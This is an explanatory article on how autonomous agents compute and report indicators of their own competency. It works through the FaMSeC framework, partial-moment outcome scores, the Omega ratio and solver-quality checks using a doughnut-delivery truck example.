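# How machines compute indicators of their own competency and report them to people

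## What a competency indicator is and what it is for

In competency self-assessment, an autonomous system estimates whether it can do a particular task to a required standard and reports that estimate to the person in charge. The systems include delivery robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and language models. Engineers in this field often start by comparing machines with people. People who take on a job generally know whether they can do it, but the aerospace engineer Nisar Ahmed remarks in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Solving AI's (over)confidence problem* that programmers do not build machines that way. The gap matters most when the supervisor is far from the machine. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* begins with aircraft that fly out of sight, which supervisors must judge from complex sensor and telemetry data.

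A competency indicator is a score that compares the results predicted by a system's own calculations to the level that someone has set as acceptable.

### The doughnut truck

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with a simple example. An autonomous truck carries doughnuts across a road network to a destination. A motorcycle gang roams the same roads and steals the doughnuts if it intercepts the truck. Nobody knows exactly where the gang is, but the truck's software can estimate the gang's position from ground sensor readings. Some routes let the software locate the gang before the truck heads for its destination, but they take much longer. Quicker routes raise the risk of capture. A human dispatcher supervises the truck. She has no detailed knowledge of the software and can only approve the run or cancel it before it starts.

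To decide well, she needs to know whether the software can handle this particular run. The software is the agent. It consists of the algorithms, models and data that choose the truck's moves, including any approximations they contain. The truck is not part of the agent, since a company could install the same agent in every vehicle of a fleet or, with more work, in a drone. The context includes the road layout, the choice of sensors, the traffic, the weather and the state of the onboard processor. An agent that plans well on a cool morning may plan badly when its processor overheats, so people can judge its competency only for a specified context.

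A run produces outcomes such as the time to delivery, the number of times the gang caught the truck, the number of damaged doughnuts and the truck's courtesy to other road users. The evaluator is whoever judges those outcomes. It could be the dispatcher, the owner of the bakery, a city official, a separate monitoring program or the agent itself, and each would bring a different competency standard. For example, the owner may care about the fraction of doughnuts that arrive intact, while the official may care about police tickets.

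The competency indicator is a function that takes the outcomes, the context and the standard and returns a score. It uses what Israelsen and colleagues call problem-solving statistics, which show by how much the agent is likely to beat or miss the standard. If the dispatcher halves the permitted delivery time, the score should fall, even though neither the agent nor the roads have changed. She sees the competency report on her screen, which may give the score as a number, a phrase or a coloured bar.

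### How the agent picks its route

The formulas for these scores build on the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of decisions under uncertainty that has four parts. The states are the possible situations, here the positions of the truck and the gang. The actions are the truck's possible moves at each step: go straight, turn left, turn right, go back or stay put. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. The rewards are points for each step, which Israelsen and colleagues set at −100 for every step on which the truck is neither caught nor at its goal, −1,000 for capture and +1,000 for arrival. A truck that spends six steps on the road and then arrives collects 1,000 − 600 = 400 points.

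A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its value in a given state *s* is the average total reward that it will collect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible chance outcomes, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95, a 1,000-point reward for arriving ten steps from now counts as about 599 points today. The best policy is the one with the highest value in every state.

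The rewards shape how the truck behaves. The truck loses 100 points for each step, so ten steps of delay lose it as many points as a capture. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) used an earlier version of the example, in which a robot vehicle leads a VIP's convoy away from a pursuer. That version deducted 1 point for a step and 1,000 for a capture, so a long detour lost few points compared with a capture. Designers adjust such numbers until the vehicle behaves sensibly, and the totals may mean nothing to a dispatcher. This is one reason to keep the competency standard separate from the rewards.

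Finding the best policy exactly means working through every state and action repeatedly until the values settle. This takes too long for a large road network, so most practical planners (called "solvers" in the technical papers) approximate. A popular method is Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the truck's present state, the search tries an action and simulates what follows, down to a fixed depth. It uses the rewards from that simulation to correct its estimate of the action's worth, then repeats, favouring actions that have done well but still trying some that it has hardly explored. When the time or the number of simulations runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Three settings govern the search: the number of simulations, the depth, and the balance between promising and untried actions. With enough computing time, the result can get as close to the best policy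 as desired. But a shallow search on a slow processor may never simulate as far as the junction where the gang would catch the truck.

The example simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent knows the gang's position at every step, as it would if reliable sensors covered the whole network. An ordinary Markov decision process requires this knowledge. Without it, the agent must plan over probabilities of where the gang might be, which makes the mathematics more complex. Israelsen and colleagues use the simpler version and argue that much the same self-assessment applies to the harder one.

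Once the agent has a policy and a model of the roads and the gang, it can also use them to assess itself. It simulates the delivery many times, records how each run ends, and then scores the resulting spread of possible outcomes against the standard.

### From hand-coded scores to five factors

Hutchins and colleagues coined the term "machine self-confidence" in 2015 for an agent's assessment of its own ability to do an assigned task. According to Israelsen and colleagues, designers wrote the first scores by hand rather than deriving them from simulation. An expert judged where each capability of the system would break down, and the display showed the operator that judgement. The method makes good use of what designers know, but someone has to supply a value for every situation the system might meet.

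Aitken and colleagues proposed in 2016 to compute the scores instead, from quantities the agent already produces when it plans. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) compares this goal to the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a vehicle's position from noisy sensors. The filter also computes the likely size of its own error, and engineers can check that figure against simulations and real data. A planning agent should likewise be able to estimate its own limits in a way that people can test.

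This work produced a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC). It splits self-confidence into five indicators, one for each part of the decision process that can go wrong.

| Factor | Question | A change to the delivery problem that should lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Did the agent turn the supervisor's wishes into the right task? | The dispatcher revises her preferences and the software has to translate them into new rewards |
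| Model validity | Is the agent's model a good enough stand-in for the real world? | The model divides time and space more coarsely |
| Solver quality | Is the planner good enough for this task? | The tree search runs fewer simulations |
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely outcomes acceptable? | The truck must first pass through a place far from its goal, or the deadline moves closer |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs suggest? | The truck has done badly on the same roads before |

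The right-hand column gives the directions in which Israelsen and colleagues expect a sensible indicator to move. These directions are design requirements, not measurements, and Israelsen and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete.

Two of the five, outcome assessment and solver quality, have worked-out computations. Model validity can be partly computed, because statisticians have long had tests of how well a model fits a record of events, but a truck on its first delivery in a new town has no such record. The remaining two are harder because they concern how people set up the problem, where there are few numbers to compare.

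The question of user intent has two parts, correctness and coverage. Correctness is whether the rewards rank routes as the dispatcher would. Researchers could assess this by adapting existing techniques for inferring what someone values from their choices. Coverage is whether the states, actions and rewards describe everything about the task that matters to her. If she cares about potholes and the model leaves them out, adjusting the rewards won't help. Israelsen and colleagues know of no method that measures coverage. Any such method would also have to give the same score to every equally good description of the task, and there are infinitely many.

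Past experience presents a different problem, because it is valuable for what the model leaves out. Suppose fuel becomes expensive and the gang changes its habits, either giving up the chase after a fixed number of steps or lying in wait where escape is difficult. The truck's model contains neither habit, but another company's truck may have encountered them last week, and a good indicator of past experience would use that. No one has yet worked out how much a run by another truck, on other roads with other cargo, should count in tonight's score.

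The unfinished factors limit what the finished ones can show. Israelsen and Ahmed studied outcome assessment and solver quality by assuming that the other factors were ideal, as if the agent understood the user perfectly and its models described the task exactly. A high outcome score therefore means that the delivery will probably go well, provided that the model is right and the agent is solving the problem the dispatcher had in mind. A single overall score would hide those conditions. Israelsen and colleagues suggest showing the indicators side by side or reporting only the lowest, but how best to combine them is still an open question.

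*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir) sorts the methods into those that rely on statistical tests, those that learn a model of competency, and those that reason from knowledge experts have written down. FaMSeC belongs mainly to the first group, though it borrows from the other two.

### What an indicator adds to other checks

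A competency indicator applies to a particular agent, in a particular context, judged against a particular standard. A test result, such as the truck completing 90 per cent of its trial deliveries, is an average over many trials, but the dispatcher is dealing with one map, on which the gang may be blocking the only road to the goal. An indicator can also differ from a plain probability of success by taking account of margins. If two agents are equally likely, and almost certain, to meet a deadline, the one expected to arrive with a second to spare is in a weaker position than the one expected to arrive ten minutes early.

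Explanations of single actions serve a different purpose from competency indicators. Much research on explainable AI aims to show why an agent turned left at a junction, or in which situations a wrong move would have the worst consequences. Such work usually assumes that the agent can do the job. The dispatcher first needs to know whether it can, and she can get a useful answer without understanding any turn of the route.

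Formal verification can give stronger guarantees than a competency indicator. Engineers write the task in a logical language, and a program then proves whether the agent will satisfy it. If the task involves no chance, the answer is a definite yes or no. But translating an ordinary request into exact logic is laborious, and the computation grows quickly when there is uncertainty, so engineers often settle for probability bounds and conservative approximations. FaMSeC currently has no formal guarantees. Israelsen and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, which seems right, because it is useful to have both a proof that the truck will never leave the road network and an estimate of its odds of success tonight.

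One could also list the assumptions behind the agent's design and check each of them during the run. Israelsen and colleagues think this is valuable but doubt that it is enough. A complex agent depends on a great many assumptions, and checking them all could take more computing than planning the route. A broken assumption also does not necessarily mean that the agent will fail. For example, the truck may still get through if the gang's motorcycles break down. Scoring predicted outcomes avoids the list by looking at the combined consequences of the assumptions. But the simulator contains only what its designers put into it, so a danger they never thought of does not affect the score.

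### Before, during and after the task

The dispatcher needs an assessment before the run to make her decision. An assessment during the run could help her respond when a street closes, and one afterwards could show whether the truck needs better software or hardware. The indicators are much the same in all three cases, but the data differ. Before the run, the data come from simulation. Once the run has begun, the agent can compare its predictions with what happened.

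A competency score computed before a task can become inaccurate if conditions change during it. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested this in a simulation where an agent had to carry cargo across a 50-by-50 grid to one of three goals. Craters could disable the agent, and dust zones made its movements erratic. In one condition, the agent chose its goal at random. In the second, it computed a confidence score for each goal at the start and headed for the one with the highest score. In the third, it also compared its observations with its predictions at every step, and when they differed too much, it recomputed the scores and could switch goals. When the obstacles stayed where the agent's map showed them, the two scoring methods did equally well and both beat random choice. Conlon and colleagues then moved the obstacles at the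 tenth step without updating the map. Over 100 attempts per condition, the agent that could recompute its scores made significantly more deliveries than the one that scored the goals only once.

The test was favourable because, apart from the out-of-date obstacles, the agent's model of the world was a copy of the simulator. A real truck's model would be wrong in many other ways. No human took part, so the result concerns the agent's own choice of goal, not a supervisor's decision. The result does give a reason to recheck only when something surprising happens, because repeating the full simulation at every step uses computing time without any benefit while nothing has changed.

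### From a score to a better decision

Writers on competency reports often say the reports should help people trust machines appropriately. *Dave…I can assure you …that it's going to be all right …* (2017), a survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, treats them as one kind of "algorithmic assurance", meaning a feature of an agent that affects how much users trust it. Trust differs from reliance. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues defines trust as a user's willingness to depend on a system and sense of security in doing so, while reliance is what the user then does. A dispatcher may tell a researcher that she trusts the truck but cancel the run because the order is valuable, while a colleague who distrusts it may approve every run because he has no other way to deliver. Researchers measure trust with questionnaires and reliance by observing decisions. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency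 Self-Assessment* (2022) similarly examines an operator's trust and task performance as separate effects of a report.

Reliance is the better test of whether a report is useful. IDA, a US defence research institute, has a similar view of transparency in general. It considers outputs that make a machine easier to understand worth having when they lead people to rely on it more appropriately or give stakeholders more confidence in the claims made about it. For the dispatcher, appropriate reliance means approving the runs that the truck can handle and cancelling the rest. If the truck usually gets caught, making the dispatcher trust it more on every run would be a poor result.

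The case for giving her a competency report then rests on four premises:

1. The indicator is accurate, so that the truck's actual results bear out the scores.
2. The dispatcher reads the report as its designers meant it.
3. She changes her reliance accordingly.
4. The truck and the dispatcher together do better than they would have done without the report.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. If the model underestimates the gang's speed, the report will be too optimistic, and a dispatcher who reads it correctly and follows it will lose doughnuts. The score may also be sound but the scale confusing. On a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means that the truck should just about break even, +0.3 is mildly favourable, but a dispatcher who takes it for a 30 per cent chance of success will cancel. Another dispatcher may understand the score and approve the run anyway because her employer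 counts deliveries and not losses. The fourth premise can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. The report may change the dispatcher's mind only about borderline runs, where approving and cancelling have about the same expected outcome, so the day's total hardly changes.

Each premise also needs different evidence. Engineers can test the first by running the truck and comparing scores with results, without recruiting participants. Testing the second requires asking people what they think a report means, and testing the third requires watching what they do with it. Testing the fourth requires a comparison group of dispatchers who made the same decisions without a report.

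## Scoring the likely outcomes of a task

Outcome assessment is one of the two FaMSeC indicators with a worked-out computation. It converts the margins by which simulated results beat or miss the standard into a score between −1 and +1.

### Why the agent's own value function is not enough

A planning agent already estimates its performance as the average discounted reward, V(s). Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons why the obvious indicator, a comparison of V(s) with a minimum that the evaluator sets, works badly.

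One practical reason is that V has a separate value in every state, so the evaluator would have to choose a minimum for every arrangement of truck and gang, including ones that will almost never occur.

V is also limited because it is an average. Suppose one policy earns 100 points on every run, while a second earns 1,100 points on half its runs and loses 900 on the other half. A dispatcher with a single truck would want to know which of the two she is about to approve, but V is 100 for both. Averaging also combines gains with losses, so frequent quick arrivals can hide a serious risk of capture.

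The scale of V is also arbitrary. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, V grows tenfold but the truck takes the same turns. V therefore has no natural threshold between acceptable and unacceptable values.

Israelsen and colleagues respond by introducing a "meta-utility", a measure of how well the agent's decision-making as a whole meets the evaluator's wishes. It is separate from the utility that the planner maximises, so the evaluator can choose it after the policy exists, without considering whether a planner could use it. They want a policy with a higher value to get a higher meta-utility too, and they want the meta-utility to compare results with the standard in a similar way to a person.

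For the second requirement, they draw on cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992 to describe how people judge uncertain outcomes. Unlike the standard theory of rational choice, it holds that people judge a result as a gain or loss from a reference point, not by the final total alone, and that they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. It also holds that they give too much weight to the probability of extreme outcomes and too little to that of average ones. The theory represents these effects with two curves, one that converts results into felt gains and losses and one that distorts the probabilities.

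To use the full theory, an engineer would have to estimate both curves for each supervisor, which is difficult. Israelsen and colleagues choose a simpler measure from finance, the ratio of the upper partial moment to the lower partial moment. This ratio keeps the reference point, which becomes the competency standard, and still separates gains from losses.

The simpler measure leaves out the rest of prospect theory. It counts a shortfall of ten points exactly as much as an excess of ten points, and it uses undistorted probabilities. A more general version raises excesses and shortfalls to different powers and can reproduce the theory's utilities, but its numerator and denominator are then in different units. Prospect theory therefore gives a reason for building the score around gains and losses, but it doesn't show that a dispatcher will feel about a particular run the way its score suggests.

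### From simulated runs to a score

The agent begins by simulating the task many times under the policy it intends to follow. Each run produces a result *z*. For the truck, *z* is the total undiscounted reward, but any number works if a higher value always means a better outcome. The evaluator sets *z\**, the minimum acceptable result.

For each run that beats the standard, the agent records the excess, *z* − *z\**. For each run that misses it, the agent records the shortfall, *z\** − *z*. The upper partial moment (UPM) is the average excess, with a zero for every run that missed. The lower partial moment (LPM) is the average shortfall, with a zero for every run that did not miss. Both averages are over all the runs:

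UPM = E[max(z − z\*, 0)]

LPM = E[max(z\* − z, 0)]

The ratio UPM/LPM equals 1 when the two balance. It falls towards 0 as shortfalls dominate and grows without limit as excesses dominate. To make it easier to read, Israelsen and colleagues squash it onto a scale from −1 to +1:

score = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

The constant *k* sets how steeply the score changes near the balance point. With *k* = 1, the formula is simply

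score = (UPM − LPM) / (UPM + LPM)

A ratio of 2 gives a score of 0.33 with *k* = 1 and 0.60 with *k* = 2. The value of *k* never affects which of two agents scores higher or whether a score is positive.

Suppose that in ten simulated runs the truck arrives seven times, after six steps each time, and the gang catches it three times, after three steps each time. Arriving earns 1,000 points, capture loses 1,000 and each step on the road loses 100, so each arrival is worth 400 points and each capture −1,300. The dispatcher sets *z\** at zero, so the truck must arrive within ten steps to break even. The UPM is 0.7 × 400 = 280 and the LPM is 0.3 × 1,300 = 390, so the score is −110/670, or about −0.16. The score is negative even though the truck arrives on 70 per cent of its runs, because a capture loses more than three times as many points as an arrival gains.

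UPM minus LPM is the average result minus the standard, a fact that also appears in the version of the ratio in *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* (2020). A positive score therefore means that the average result beats the standard, and a score of zero means that it meets the standard. UPM plus LPM is the average distance from the standard in either direction. At *k* = 1, the score is the difference divided by the sum, which is the average margin as a share of the average distance.

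The score is +1 whenever no simulated run falls short, however narrow the margins. A truck that always arrives a second before its deadline gets the same +1 as one that always arrives ten minutes early. The size of the margin affects the score only when some runs fail.

A score of +1 also doesn't prove that failure is impossible. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance on each run, a batch of 1,000 simulated runs will not include it about 37 per cent of the time. The LPM will then omit the loss that matters most. More runs reduce this risk, but the computation needed rises with the number of runs and the length of the longest run.

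All this assumes that the agent has a model of the world to simulate. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that full outcome predictions are much harder to get from agents that learn by trial and error without building such a model.

### Equal scores from very different risks

A few small cases show what the score can and cannot distinguish. Each has a standard of *z\** = 0 and only two possible results.

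In the first case, from Israelsen and colleagues, the agent has equal chances of +25 and −5. The UPM is 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 and the LPM is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The ratio is 5 and the score is 10/15, or 0.67. The agent is as likely to miss the standard as to meet it, but it scores well because its successes are five times as large as its failures.

An agent with a 95 per cent chance of +1 and a 5 per cent chance of −9.5 has a UPM of 0.95 and an LPM of 0.475, so the ratio is 2 and the score is 0.33. The agent could be a delivery service that nearly always makes a small profit and occasionally loses a truck.

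Another agent has a 5 per cent chance of +38 and a 95 per cent chance of −1. Its UPM is 1.9 and its LPM is 0.95, so the ratio is again 2 and the score is again 0.33, although this agent misses the standard 19 times out of 20.

The reason is easiest to see if we split the ratio in two:

UPM/LPM = (chance of success ÷ chance of failure) × (average excess when it succeeds ÷ average shortfall when it fails)

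The ratio is 19 × 1/9.5 = 2 for the reliable agent and 1/19 × 38 = 2 for the gambler. A small chance of success with a large margin can produce the same ratio as a large chance with a small margin, and the score depends only on that product. The score is therefore not a probability of success, and it isn't enough on its own to recover that probability.

The score also doesn't reflect the overall size of the possible gains and losses. Equal chances of +1 and −1 give zero, and so do equal chances of +1,000 and −1,000. An evaluator who can absorb small losses but not large ones would need more information than this score provides.

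These cases also show that the partial-moment score doesn't always meet the first requirement for a meta-utility, that it should rise when the agent's policy improves. Israelsen and colleagues describe this requirement as an ideal. The reliable agent averages 0.475 and the gambler averages 0.95. If *z* is total reward and discounting makes little difference, the gambler's policy has twice the value but the same score. If the gambler's small loss grows from −1 to −1.1, its score drops below the reliable agent's, even though its average is still higher.

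### When the score does give a probability

The measure can be generalized by raising each excess and each shortfall to a power α, called the order, before averaging. The calculations so far used order 1. Order 2 squares them, so large ones count for much more. Order 0 turns each of them into 1, so the averages depend only on how many runs exceeded or fell short.

Let *p* be the probability of success, meaning the probability of beating the standard, and suppose that no run lands exactly on it. At order 0 the UPM is *p* and the LPM is 1 − *p*. The ratio is the odds of success, and at *k* = 1 the score is

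[p − (1 − p)] / [p + (1 − p)] = 2p − 1

A score of 0.3 therefore means a 65 per cent chance of success at order 0, but at order 1 it is compatible with almost any chance of success.

| Possible results, with z\* = 0 | Chance of success | Score, order 0 | Score, order 1 | Score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +25 or −5, equally likely | 50% | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| +1 (95%) or −9.5 (5%) | 95% | 0.90 | 0.33 | −0.65 |
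| +38 (5%) or −1 (95%) | 5% | −0.90 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

Order 0 ranks the reliable agent above the gambler because it succeeds more often, while order 2 ranks the gambler higher because it has the largest gain. Choosing an order therefore means judging what matters in the task. Israelsen and colleagues prefer order 1 because people can understand an average gain or loss relative to a standard, while order 0 ignores margins and higher orders would be hard for a non-specialist to interpret. They recommend order 0 when the task has only two outcomes or when the margin makes little difference. A medical delivery that is useless after a certain hour would be one such task.

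Israelsen and colleagues use the name "Omega ratio" for the order 0 ratio, the plain odds of success, but in finance it means the order 1 ratio. *Downside Risk analysis applied to Hedge Funds universe* shows that the Omega function equals the ratio of the first-order partial moments. The function takes an investment's cumulative curve, which gives the probability of a return at or below each level, and divides the area above the curve to the right of the threshold by the area under the curve to the left. The formula in *Robust Optimization Approaches for Portfolio Selection* is also the order 1 ratio. For equal chances of +25 and −5, an engineer following Israelsen and colleagues would report an Omega of 1, and a fund analyst would report 5.

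The verbal definitions do little to prevent the mix-up. *Omega and Sharpe ratio* (2019) describes Omega as a "probability-weighted ratio of gains over losses", which a reader could easily mistake for a ratio of two probabilities. The 2018 paper by Israelsen and colleagues explains the partial-moment score by how much probability lies on each side of a baseline, which describes order 0 better than order 1. Anyone comparing published scores should check the formula, because the name doesn't show which order a score uses.

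Finance has also produced criticisms of the order 1 ratio, or Omega, that carry over to machines. *Omega and Sharpe ratio* proves that for elliptical distributions, a large class of roughly symmetric ones, the portfolio with the best Omega also has the best Sharpe ratio, an older measure that divides the average return above a benchmark by the spread of returns. By this argument, Omega adds little when choosing investments whose returns form a single symmetric hump. But a delivery truck either arrives or gets caught, so its results form two separate clusters. The proof doesn't cover that case, so the objection is weaker for the truck than for funds.

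A second criticism is more serious. *On the (Ab)use of Omega?* (Caporin, 2018) shows that Omega can conflict with second-order stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if everyone who wants more and dislikes risk would prefer it. When two agents fall short of the standard by the same amount on average, the more erratic one gets the better score. For example, an agent that always misses the standard by exactly one point scores −1. An agent that finishes three points above the standard half the time and five points below it the other half also falls short by one point on average, but it scores −0.25.

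A cautious evaluator should find it perverse to rank the erratic agent above the steady one. But an evaluator with a hard minimum might accept the erratic agent, since the steady one never meets the standard. *Omega Compatibility* (Bernard, Caporin and colleagues, 2023) later defined a strict and a non-strict sense in which Omega can agree with the principle. Supervisors should be wary of rankings among agents with negative scores. When the average result is above the standard, more spread around the same average lowers the score, as one would want.

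### Scoring ranked outcomes

Total reward describes many tasks poorly. The dispatcher may find it easier to rank capture as the worst result, being stuck on the road as better, and a late arrival as better still. Generalized outcome assessment (GOA) uses such a ranking. The evaluator sorts all possible outcomes into classes, numbered from worst to best, so that every run falls into exactly one class. The standard *z\** is then the lowest acceptable class.

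The partial moments become sums over the classes, with P(z) as the share of simulated runs that end in class *z*:

upper sum = Σ (z − z\* + 1) P(z), over classes at or above z\*

lower sum = Σ (z\* − z) P(z), over classes below z\*

The score is computed from the two sums as before. The extra 1 in the upper sum gives credit for runs that land exactly in the threshold class. Without it, those runs would not count, although the evaluator has declared them acceptable.

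Suppose the truck's four classes are capture (0), still on the road when time runs out (1), late arrival (2) and arrival on time (3), with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The dispatcher will accept any arrival, so *z\** = 2. The upper sum is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, and the lower sum is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Their ratio is 2.75, and the score is 0.7/1.5, or 0.47. Without the extra 1, the upper sum would be 0.4 and the score would be zero.

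A score of zero therefore has a slightly different meaning here than it had for continuous results. In this example, the average class is exactly 2, the same as the standard, but the score is clearly positive. If the only classes are failure and success, and success is the standard, the formula gives the odds of success and the score is again 2*p* − 1.

The main weakness of the discrete version is that it does arithmetic on ranks. It treats the step from capture to being stuck as equal to the step from late to on time, and few bakery owners would agree. The score also depends on the number of classes. If the dispatcher splits the top class into "on time" and "early", with half of its probability in each, the score rises from 0.47 to 0.53, even though neither the truck nor her minimum requirement has changed. Evaluators should therefore fix the classes before they compare agents.

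In return, the method can combine several kinds of outcome in one ranking. The dispatcher could define the top class as an on-time arrival with no damaged doughnuts and no police tickets. Or the agent could compute a separate score for each kind of outcome and report them together, so that she does not have to weigh damaged doughnuts against delays.

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System*, applied GOA to an uncrewed aircraft that had to observe several targets. They found that GOA captured changes in the aircraft's ability to meet or exceed the mission outcomes the user specified. The aircraft's software relied on learning, which suggests that GOA can be used beyond small road maps like the truck's, as long as the agent can still predict how its missions will end.

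### What the simulated deliveries showed

Israelsen and colleagues tested the order 1 score on the doughnut truck, with total undiscounted reward as the result and *z\** = 0 as the standard. They computed the best policy exactly, so approximations in planning could not cause a poor score.

On one typical road network, 10,000 simulated deliveries fell into two clusters, arrivals and captures, with slightly more captures. The score was below zero. No other policy would have earned more reward on average in that model, so the researchers concluded that the roads and starting positions made the standard hard to reach.

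They then compared three networks of decreasing difficulty, with 1,000 runs on each. On the hardest, the truck could not reach its goal without running into the gang, and the score indicated that it had no chance. The second network gave the truck a better chance of escape but had few routes to the goal, so a delivery still depended on the gang moving the right way, and the score remained low. The third had several escape routes and several paths to the goal, and the score was much higher. The agent's planning method and rewards were the same throughout.

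A low score may mean that the job is too hard rather than that the software is faulty. In that case, repairing the truck would not help, but the dispatcher could start it from somewhere else, wait until the gang moves, or relax the deadline. She cannot tell from the score which explanation applies, because a planner that stops before finding a good policy can produce the same low score on an easy map.

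The planner chose the policy that was best for the rewards and did not try to maximise the score. The penalty for each step encouraged the truck to take risks to arrive sooner. Israelsen and colleagues note that the score reflected the truck's ability to reach the goal quickly much more than its ability to evade the gang. A truck with different rewards might have waited for the gang to pass. Removing the penalty for delay would not be a neat solution, because it would change the meaning of total reward, and zero would no longer stand for an arrival within ten steps. Separate scores for speed and safety would be easier to interpret.

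### Choosing the standard

The agent can compute everything in the score except *z\**, which the evaluator has to supply, perhaps from a company policy, an engineering specification or the rules of a professional or legal body. Israelsen and colleagues consider this a limitation of their approach, and they expect that finding evaluators who know enough to choose *z\** without bias could sometimes take major effort.

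An agent cannot improve its score against an outside standard by changing what counts as success. This protection is weaker if the standard uses the same rewards as the planner, because a designer might unintentionally build an agent whose rewards happen to favour the standard. The agent would then score well without serving the supervisor any better. This is less likely when the standard is defined by outcomes the evaluator cares about, such as delivery times or intact doughnuts.

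A small change to the standard can change the score a great deal, even when the chance of success stays the same. In the example of ten deliveries, the truck scored −0.16 when it had to arrive within ten steps. If the dispatcher allows twelve steps, *z\** falls from 0 to −200, the UPM rises to 420, the LPM falls to 330, and the score becomes +0.12. The same seven runs meet the standard under both limits, because every successful delivery took only six steps. Caporin found a similar sensitivity in finance, where Omega can select portfolios that closely match those of older methods, depending on the threshold.

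Two scores are therefore comparable only if they refer to the same standard. A manager who wants a fleet to look capable can raise its scores by lowering the standard.

One remedy is to compute the score for several standards and plot the results as a curve, which Israelsen and colleagues call a confidence profile. The agent can reuse the same simulated runs for every point, so the extra computation is small. The curve can only fall or stay level as the standard gets stricter, and for continuous results at order 1 it crosses zero at the average result. The shape of the curve separates the reliable agent from the gambler, although they have identical scores at *z\** = 0:

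| Standard z\* | +1 (95%) or −9.5 (5%) | +38 (5%) or −1 (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| −2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −0.01 |
| 10 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

The reliable agent's score drops sharply once the evaluator requires a full point, because the agent never earns more than that. The rare large loss keeps its score below 1 even under lenient standards. The gambler is certain to meet any standard up to −1 point, and its small chance of a large gain keeps its score above −1 even under demanding standards. An evaluator who can tolerate losing one point but not nine would choose the gambler, while one who needs a gain on most runs would choose the reliable agent.

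The whole curve contains much more information than any single point on it. *Downside Risk analysis applied to Hedge Funds universe* notes that the inventors of Omega regard the function, taken over all thresholds, as another way of writing the full probability distribution. The same holds for the score at order 1, because each value of the score corresponds to exactly one value of the ratio. A dispatcher with a minute to decide could use three points instead of the full distribution: the deadline she has promised the customer, the latest time at which the customer would still accept the doughnuts, and the point at which the run would lose money.

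## Scoring the planner and the model behind the forecast

An outcome score depends on the quality of the planner that chose the route and the accuracy of the model that simulated it, but does not measure either. FaMSeC has a separate indicator for each, solver quality for the planner and model validity for the model.

### An easy map with the worst possible score

Israelsen and colleagues demonstrate the problem on the easiest of their three road networks, where the truck has several ways to escape the gang. They simulated deliveries under a finished policy and under an unfinished one, which the planner had produced before its calculations settled. Every delivery under the unfinished policy ended with a negative total reward, so the outcome score was −1.

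The forecast of −1 was correct, because the truck would almost certainly have failed if it had set off with that policy. But a map on which the gang blocks the only road to the goal also gives −1. In this case, unlike on that map, the dispatcher only needs to let the planner finish.

In *Machine Self-Confidence in Autonomous Systems via Meta-Analysis of Decision Processes*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2019) compare the planner to an athlete. A skilled athlete may know the match is already lost, while a poor one may be too naive to judge the chances of winning.

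The outcome score is a fair measure of the delivery job only if the planner is good. Solver quality doesn't depend on the outcome score in the same way, because it compares two planners on the same job, however hard that job is. If every route leads to capture, a bad planner does no worse than a good one, so improving the planner would not help.

The outcome and solver scores both depend on model validity, because both come from simulations inside the model. If the model makes the gang slower than it really is, both scores can be high even though the truck's planned escapes would fail on the road. A low outcome score is not evidence against the model, which may exactly describe a map where the truck has little chance of succeeding.

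Improving one part of the agent can also make another worse. If a designer uses smaller map cells and shorter time steps, the model gets closer to reality, but the tree search has more states to explore. Without more computing time, the search produces a worse policy, and the outcome score may fall too.

### Comparing the planner with a trusted one

The ideal standard for judging a planner is the best possible policy, but an agent that could compute that policy would not need an approximate planner. Israelsen and colleagues instead use a reference planner, the "trusted solver", which can use more time, memory or processing power than the truck has on board. It doesn't have to be optimal, but it must be able to handle any delivery problem the truck might face.

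They chose to compare two planners by the total rewards that their policies earn in simulation, which works for any kind of planner. They decided against comparing the values that the planners give to each state, because a tree search examines only the states it can reach from the starting point, while an exact method covers all of them. They also decided against comparing how many states each policy covers, because a policy can cover every state badly. Simulation takes time, though usually less than finding the policy, and outcome assessment can reuse the simulated rewards.

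The trusted reference planner is too slow to run before every delivery. Israelsen and colleagues therefore borrow an idea from research on "empirical hardness models", which use a problem's features to predict how long an algorithm will take to solve it. Engineers run the reference planner on many training tasks and simulate deliveries under each policy it produces. They then train a surrogate, a fast substitute for the reference planner, to predict the average and spread of that planner's rewards from features such as the number of junctions, how reliably the truck makes its turns, and the search settings. On a new road network, the truck simulates deliveries with only its own planner and compares the result with the surrogate's prediction.

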